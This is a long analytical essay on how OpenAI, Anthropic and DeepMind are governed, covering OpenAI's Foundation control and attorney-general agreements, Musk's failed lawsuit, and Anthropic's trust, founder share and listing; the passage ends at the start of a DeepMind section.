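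On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Attorney General Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Earlier that month, OpenAI had dropped the most disputed part of its conversion plan, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation.

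Jennings attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, while OpenAI describes a constructive dialogue with their offices. Both accounts are self-interested, and OpenAI was also facing the petition and Musk's lawsuit at the time. But the attorneys general had the most leverage, because either could have sued to stop the transaction, and OpenAI had reason to avoid a long fight while it was raising money.

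### Who owns the company and who appoints its directors

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. If shareholders elected the board in the usual way, Microsoft alone could outvote the Foundation, and the other owners combined would have almost three times the Foundation's votes.

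They can't do so because the Foundation's control comes from a separate class of share. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between Bonta and the nonprofit, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds the Class N common stock. It would keep this power even if its economic stake fell to 1%. The stake does seem to have shrunk since the closing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* put the company's valuation at $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict. On these figures, the Foundation owned about 23% of the company.

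Investors' returns are no longer capped, and the Foundation now profits from its own 26% stake. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, an increase that large would make the company worth over $5 trillion.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, because it was giving up its claim to the enormous profits that successful AGI might bring. OpenAI counters that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. How fair the exchange was depends on how likely those profits are, which nobody knows.

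The change also gives the Foundation a financial interest in every rise in the share price, whereas the old nonprofit gained little from ordinary commercial success because its share began only above the cap. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, since a richer Foundation can give more to charity. But the Foundation is also meant to guard the mission, and delaying a profitable model would reduce the value of its own endowment.

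### The Foundation's powers over the company

The Foundation can appoint and remove directors, but the memorandum describes only its power to appoint them as "sole". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the right to remove directors is not exclusive. If other stockholders used such a right, they could remove a director they found too cautious. Only the Foundation could appoint the replacement, though, and it could choose someone with the same views.

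OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for several kinds of decision:

- changing its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- selling the company or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N stock, or creating other shares that vote on the election of directors (with an exception for Class B common stock, whose rights the memorandum does not set out);
- amending its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

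Stockholders therefore cannot vote the Foundation's rights away, however large their majority. The Foundation's board can still give those rights up, because the memorandum leaves any decision to relinquish the Class N stock to the board. The protection lasts only as long as the board wants to keep it, and a few new directors who see no need for it could eventually undo what the two states negotiated.

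### When directors must disregard investors

Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, but OpenAI Group's charter makes an exception. On "safety and security issues," its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. For example, if three more months of safety tests would cost the company $2 billion in sales, directors would have to ignore that loss when deciding whether to run them.

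In practice it may be hard to tell where the rule applies, because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Releasing a model that might help someone attack a power grid surely falls under the rule, but dividing computing power between product launches and safety research could count as a budget decision, in which investors' interests are allowed to matter. The Superalignment team complained about this kind of decision before OpenAI disbanded the team.

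Directors can also defend commercial decisions as serving the mission. A director might sincerely believe that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that OpenAI therefore needs the revenue. The charter allows this reasoning as long as the director's concern is for humanity rather than the stockholders, but a court would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

### The Safety and Security Committee

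The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware and California agreements both describe these powers, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

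Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is entitled to all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they are given on safety. This addresses a weakness of the old board, which got no advance notice from managers of ChatGPT's release. He still relies on managers to recognise a problem and report it to the directors.

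Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony weakens an objection by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed or for how long, and the company may not have pushed back because the delays cost it little. OpenAI's training pauses and shelved release in 2026 are a harder test because they were expensive.

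Staffing is a more serious concern. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with any staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision in any dispute. So if the committee lacks its own analysts, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation hasn't asked for them. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a body that can stop a release, although it may mean little because he was answering a question about research staff.

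### What the attorneys general can enforce

California has the clearer means of enforcement. Its memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a state court in San Francisco resolves disputes under it. The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction of the Foundation's Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review any of these changes at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers of the company must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet them twice a year.

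The memorandum gives California's attorney general a right to notice, which is weaker than a veto. If the Foundation decided to sell its control, he would have three weeks to study the deal and, if necessary, ask a court to block it, but he could not block it himself. The memorandum also sets no penalties for a breach, and its only parties are the state and the Foundation. To enforce it, California would therefore have to act against the Foundation, which would then have to make its company comply.

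Some of OpenAI's promises, such as the annual public report on progress towards its mission, are easy to check, but others are nearly impossible to check from outside. The charter says directors must ignore profit on safety questions, but an official can find out what they considered only from minutes, emails or testimony. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain could rate OpenAI's compliance with many of the conditions only as "presumed", because the relevant documents and meetings were private.

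Delaware's statement contains largely the same commitments and entitles its attorney general to advance notice of significant governance changes. Both officials can also rely on their general powers over charities. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, so he could reopen the matter if he learned that the company had misled him.

### Nearly the same people on two boards

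The main objection to this structure is that the Foundation and OpenAI Group share most of their directors. At the closing the Foundation had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. If no one has left either board, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board.

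The Foundation's most important power is to remove directors who neglect the mission, but at present its directors would mostly have to use it against themselves. The same person might approve a product plan as a company director and then have to judge its safety as a Foundation director. They would know what a delay would cost and would have to answer for the missed revenue at the next company meeting. Both boards' directors must disregard investors' interests, but it's hard for people to forget financial figures they have just discussed.

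OpenAI replies that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because in 2023 the independent directors knew too little about the company they were supposed to control, and a separate Foundation board might become just as isolated. But Kolter's arrangement gives a Foundation director the same information without a vote on the company's business, so OpenAI could have informed the others in the same way. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

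The attorneys general settled for a small reduction in the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board. The deadline is late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named this person by September. Directors on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers. One more independent director would give Kolter an ally, but the two of them could not outvote the others.

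*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, argues that mission guardians who choose their own successors may do too much as well as too little. Because these guardians lose no money when they harm the company, and investors cannot dismiss them, they may start a fight that ruins investors and sets back the mission. Fried and Reiter think this happened at OpenAI in 2023, and that the restructuring does little to prevent it from happening again. The Foundation still appoints every director and can block major transactions, and the charter requires directors to ignore investors on safety questions. Fried and Reiter recommend giving a large majority of stockholders the power to dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic has done.

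OpenAI's experience supports only part of their argument. The 2023 board certainly endangered the investors' money. It's less clear that the board made OpenAI less safe, since the company had begun shifting from research to products earlier, and some of the researchers who left might have gone anyway. Letting stockholders dismiss the guardians would also have a drawback, because it would give the guardians a reason to avoid the decisions that investors would dislike most.

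The two objections call for opposite remedies. Critics of the overlap want Foundation directors who have no role in the business, but Fried and Reiter would expect such directors to take reckless risks with it. Directors who help run the company are less likely to wreck it, though they are also more reluctant to stop it. In effect, OpenAI has given the Foundation very strong legal powers and appointed directors who have good reasons to use them sparingly.

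Neither objection addresses the board's lack of control over staff and computing power, which did most to defeat it in 2023. Employees still own a large part of the company, without a cap on their gains, and can still leave. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A future board could turn to other suppliers, but OpenAI would still have a very large contract with Microsoft, which offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees in 2023.

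### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to decide what the attorneys general had settled by negotiation. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In a federal suit filed in August 2024, he claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by accepting his money for a particular charitable purpose and then using it for something else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury that they "stole a charity".

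Musk sought remedies that went much further than the states' conditions. He asked for more than $100 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, and for Altman and Brockman to be removed. He also wanted the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

OpenAI answered that Musk had donated without conditions and was suing to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. In a motion before the trial, OpenAI (2025) also argued that no charitable trust existed for him to enforce and that, even if one did, he lacked standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. The charitable trust claim still went to trial.

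On 18 May 2026, after about three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft.

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which usually depends on when the harm occurred or when the plaintiff should have noticed it. Under a three-year limit, a suit filed in August 2024 can cover only harm from August 2021 or later. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury decided that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that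 OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that this was the first question on the verdict form and that the jurors didn't have to go further. They never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. They also didn't judge the restructuring of October 2025, which happened more than a year after Musk sued.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but in July 2026 press accounts still described the appeal only as something he intended to do. His company xAI went to the Ninth Circuit that summer in a separate trade secrets case. SFist reported after the verdict that an antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained unresolved. An appeal on the charity claims would probably be about when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if he won, he would most likely get another chance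 to prove his case rather than a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

The case showed why it is hard for a private person to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. Because a company's mission usually changes gradually, a donor who sues early has little evidence of harm but may miss the filing deadline by waiting for more. Musk told the court that thinking someone might steal your car is different from someone stealing it, and that he would have sued sooner if he had believed the theft had already happened. But he was a poor example of a donor taken by surprise, because he had discussed a for-profit company with the other founders before he left in 2018.

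Few other people could have brought the case. Ordinary members of the public cannot sue over OpenAI's mission, even though it is meant to benefit them. Most donors could not afford such a trial, and a jury may distrust the motives of a rival who can. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of nonprofit rules.

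This leaves the two attorneys general with most of the responsibility. They don't have to prove that they donated money or suffered a loss, and they can demand information that no donor would see. Their review achieved more than Musk's lawsuit did, because the nonprofit kept control. But they have many other duties, and a state that has approved a structure may be reluctant to admit later that it isn't working.

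### A listing on the stock market

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Some commentators then expected a listing by the end of the year at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, but the company has since postponed it. Brockman said at a Wall Street Journal conference that he thought OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cites Reuters.

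A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New shareholders could not appoint directors unless the Foundation agreed to create shares with that right, and the Foundation would have to notify California before reducing its own right to appoint them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the offering. OpenAI could answer the question about the contract by publishing it.

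A listing would also let many more people sue. To sue over the balancing duty, a stockholder now needs a 2% holding, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. After a listing on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million would be enough. Some of these investors might try to defend the mission, but most people buy shares to make money. Directors would also see every day, in the share price, how much investors think a delay will cost. About nine of those directors must disregard that figure when they decide whether a model is safe.

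## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and founders who hold the votes

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders held a new share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors bought about $81 billion of stock but cannot decide who fills any of the seven seats unless the founders disagree.

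All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They designed their own company differently, with no nonprofit parent and a trust whose power comes almost entirely from its right to choose directors.

### The design of 2023

The founders wrote an early version of the trust into Anthropic's first major investment documents in 2021. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. Anthropic argued at the time that PBC status allowed directors to weigh the public interest but gave them no incentive to do so, since they answered only to stockholders. The trust would be a stockholder with power over directors and no financial interest in the company.

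The trust's purpose is to ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the three-way balance that the law already requires of a PBC's directors. The trustees therefore have no duty to put safety first, and a trustee who weighed the danger and still supported a profitable release would be acting within that purpose. OpenAI's charter is stricter because it excludes investors' interests from safety decisions.

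Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, two global health organisations; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all helped to design the trust as outside counsel to the company.

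The trust gained power over the board gradually. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said young businesses often work best with simple governance, and that a slow start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure.

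Anthropic's trustees can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need, and the company must give them advance notice of certain major actions. The company can refuse a request in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the cost would far exceed the benefit. The trustees also have to know what to ask for, which is hard for people with other full-time jobs.

The designers left several ways to change the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, presumably because trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with directors they had appointed. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees' consent, and the size required was to grow as the trust gained power. Morley and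 colleagues describe this override as a failsafe that protects stockholders. Anthropic explained it by saying that such a new arrangement was unlikely to be right on the first try.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic adopted a new share structure for the listing. It has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

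| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
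| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Class F and Class A shareholders take part in the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect the other four. But *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of those four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders, or from a board on which they have allies, the trust can fill only three seats by itself, the same number as the founders. A dispute over the remaining seat could then leave the board evenly split. If the approval is a formality, the trust has a secure majority.

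Each continuing founder has one vote within Founder LLC, however many shares they own. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the LLC casts its 50.1% of the votes. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of its board. Controlled companies do not have to fill their nominating committees with independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, but they make the decision themselves. A founder therefore hears in advance who might join the body that oversees her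 company.

### Counting the votes

Suppose public shareholders think Anthropic tests its models for too long, and propose a resolution calling for faster releases. If every holder of Class A stock supports it and Founder LLC opposes it, the resolution fails by 49.9% to 50.1%.

The margin would be wider because the founders also own Class A stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in all, including some options and stock awards. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total and the founders own about a tenth of them. Amazon, Google and the fund together hold about a third of the company in Class N stock, which has no general vote. The founders' shares must therefore make up at least 15% of the Class A stock, which adds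 seven or eight percentage points to their 50.1% and gives them about 58% of the general vote if they vote together.

Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' majority. Class N stock turns into Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but the new votes are counted within the same 49.9% of voting power. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the open market, the founders would lose a little influence through their ordinary shares, but their Class F voting power would not change.

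Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that only four of the seven founders are needed to direct the Class F share. The share does not lapse until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so if four founders left, any two of the remaining three would control 50.1% of the vote.

Public investors can decide a general vote only if the founders cannot form a majority among themselves. In that case, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal that wins 60% of the Class A vote wins 60% of the total. Otherwise, public investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares or go to court. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares meet the $2 million threshold for a suit over the balancing duty.

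If the founders and investors disagree, the founders win any shareholder vote and can block a merger that the investors want. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### Who can overrule the trust

The override was the main reason for early doubts about the trust. A post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

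*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* provides some of those details, drawing on the charter obtained from the State of Delaware. The charter set a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for changing the trust. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which marks its reading of the post as only 75% certain, gives a general threshold of 75% of the voting stock at first and 85% later. An alternative route, in its later form, required the support of 75% of the founders' own voting stock. The post still expresses concerns but describes finding nothing worse in the charter as slightly reassuring. In later comments, its author tentatively called the threshold reasonable.

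These figures are for the private company. After the listing, different people seem to have the power to overrule the trust. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), the founders can do so if the employees join them. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) likewise describes changing the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

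The size of the majority now required is unconfirmed, and so is whether the Class F share counts towards it. If Class F counted and the old thresholds still applied, the founders would need their own 50.1% plus about 70% of the Class A vote to reach 85%, or about half of the Class A vote to reach 75%. Investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, because all the Class A stock together has only 49.9% of the vote.

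If Class F did not count, investors would have a better chance of overruling the trust. They would need 85% of the Class A stock, and the founders own about 15%, almost exactly enough to block them. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Doing so would cut the founders' share of the Class A vote to about 3%, and investors could then overrule both the trust and the founders if they were nearly unanimous.

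Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, but they based that preference on the charter Anthropic had before its listing. If thezvi is right about the new charter, investors may no longer be able to use the override without the founders' support, while the founders would need the employees' support but not the investors'.

This makes the override more dangerous to the trust in one respect. Investors are scattered and would struggle to organise a supermajority, while the founders and employees work together every day and make the decisions that the trust's directors oversee. OpenAI's executives and staff defeated its board in 2023 without any legal right to overrule it, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees seem to have such a right.

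The way Anthropic allots Class E shares may soften this. Employees who have pledged more of their stock to charity have more votes and less personal wealth at stake. They may still want a high share price because it would benefit the charities they support, and someone who gives to prevent malaria might sincerely believe that an expensive delay would lead to deaths. Even so, an employee with that motive is probably easier to persuade about a serious danger than one who is about to sell shares to buy a house.

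### A dispute over a release

A united majority of trust-elected directors should prevail on a single decision about a release. Suppose the four directors elected by the trust want three more months of tests on a finished model, and the other three want to release it. The four can outvote the three and order the delay. The founders cannot remove any of the four, because only the trust can. They could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust, but that would be a public fight over its powers, and the three months might be over before it ended.

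It is less certain that the question would reach the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, director of the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make the decision on a dangerous model. Managers may therefore decide for themselves whether a release is serious enough to need the board's approval.

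The board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026 as an appointee of the trust. Both men have run large organisations, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to test its products before selling them. The OpenAI Foundation can halt a release through its own committee, whereas Anthropic's trust can only choose directors and rely on them to act.

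### Dismissing the chief executive

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told all of them that it could not. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had gained all its powers.

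That is still true of the trust itself, but a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, and the trust can now choose most of the board. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, they could ask their four directors to dismiss him and, if those directors refused, replace them with people who would. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes this power as indirect. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's at Anthropic. The trust elected only one of five directors at the time, so her answer is more plausible now.

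Formally, the trust has more power than the chief executive, as long as it can fill its fourth seat. But a dismissal would be harder than it was at OpenAI. The trustees and directors would both have to agree, so a small group in one body could not act over a weekend unless the other was ready to support it. Anthropic's directors must also consider stockholders' interests, and a sudden dismissal could destroy hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

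The trustees would also face the threat that defeated OpenAI's directors, a mass departure of staff. Amodei is one of seven founders who left their previous employer as a group and have stayed together since. If most of them opposed his dismissal, they could seek employees' votes to overrule the trust, or leave with the people who build the models. The share structure gives the trustees no way to stop researchers from leaving, and a rival would surely offer them jobs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff.

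### The trustees

Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the five original trustees still in office. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and some time after Christiano left, the trust had not replaced either of them. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he and Zico Kolter are directors without a vote on the board of the OpenAI company. Anthropic's trust now has one empty seat, and its other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who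 advises the US government on national security.

thezvi considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety, so they may be slow to recognise a technical danger that managers play down. A defender could reply that trustees do not evaluate models. Their main task is to choose directors and to judge whether those directors are doing their job, and a former central banker has experience of resisting pressure from powerful people who want an easier policy. That defence would be stronger if the directors themselves had more technical knowledge of AI safety than a drug executive and a former White House official are likely to have.

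The trustees have no public record of opposing the company, but this may mean little. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the trust to deal mostly with long-range issues and extreme events, and not to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. If the trust works that way, years of silence are normal. A short public account of the trustees' advice, and whether the company followed it, would help outsiders tell whether the trustees are satisfied, uninformed or timid.

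Annual terms have a mixed effect on the trustees' independence. Trustees may serve any number of terms, and the other trustees, not the company's managers, decide whether to renew them. But trustees who value a good relationship with the company could still drop a colleague who often objected.

### Founders in place of investors

The new share structure moves power from investors to the founders, which protects the mission only if the founders are better guardians of it than investors. Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Protos replies that public shareholders have to take this on faith, since they cannot vote to change the arrangement.

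The founders have a record of caring about AI safety, and they have spread the power among seven people, while some companies give it to one. But they also have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, each of them had stock worth about $20 billion. If a three-month delay for tests reduced the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose $2 billion on paper. After the promised donations, each would still own about $4 billion of stock, and the same fall would cost $400 million, which is still a large sum.

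Investors with little voting power can still earn good returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies may find it easier to sell shares with few votes, so the figures do not prove that founder control raises returns. They also do not measure safety. Founders can use their freedom from investors to delay a dangerous model or to take a risk that investors would have rejected.

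The structure deals with both possibilities by letting the trust, not the founders, elect most of the board. This works only if the trustees are willing to disagree with the people who chose the first trustees and may be able to overrule the current ones.

### When the founders leave

The trust becomes stronger as the founders depart. When the Class F share lapses, the employees' Class E shares lapse too, which removes the votes that thezvi believes could overrule the trust. The Class T share has no expiry date. Public shareholders would then control the general vote and could elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the other four.

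According to The Standard, once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile investor could then replace only about a third of the board in any one year, and the trust would fill most of the seats anyway. Large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards for annual elections, because staggered terms make directors less responsive to shareholders. If someone indifferent to the mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

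This is unlikely to matter soon, because five of the seven founders would have to leave Founder LLC first, and all seven were still members at the listing. thezvi expects the share to outlast the period in which Anthropic thinks the most important decisions about AI will arise. If so, the trust will be most independent only after the decisions it was created to influence.

### The listing and the pressure it brings

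Besides the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy, the two sales raised nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold stock.

All seven private buyers received Class N shares, so they have no general vote. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold the same class. But five of the seven buyers also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that there is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to pressure the company. Still, the rights give suppliers influence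 that the share classes do not limit, much like Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic has agreed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If it still has that money, the total with the proceeds of the listing would cover those 12 months of commitments more than three times over, even with no revenue.

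Anthropic can therefore afford a delay of a few months better than almost any startup could, and its directors could not easily claim that a safety test threatened its survival. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because more than $800 billion in commitments would remain after the first year, and the company would have to pay most of it out of future revenue or new capital. Much of this spending cannot be canceled. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic would still owe that money if it stopped training and selling new models for long.

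Large customers add to the pressure. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Any of them could move to a competitor if Anthropic withheld a model they needed.

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. It also said it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Companies disclose risks broadly because shareholders may sue over the ones they leave out, so these warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic would give up. They do make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't warned.

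thezvi read the filing as an attempt to make Anthropic look as normal as possible to investors, with little emphasis on its willingness to pay real costs for safety. In his account, the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors cannot outvote the founders on how fast to pursue that plan. But founders who believe that a slower Anthropic would lose may hurry without any push from investors, and the four directors chosen by the trust would then have to restrain them.

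## DeepMind: a failed bid for independence inside Google

Unlike the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who set up their unusual structures while they still controlled their companies, DeepMind's founders had to ask a buyer for one. They made an ethics board a condition of selling the London AI lab to Google in 2014 and later spent years asking for a separate legal structure. The talks ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind has since relied on internal reviews and its leaders' influence, so its record gives some idea of how a lab with safety-minded founders behaves inside an ordinary company.

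### The ethics board of 2014

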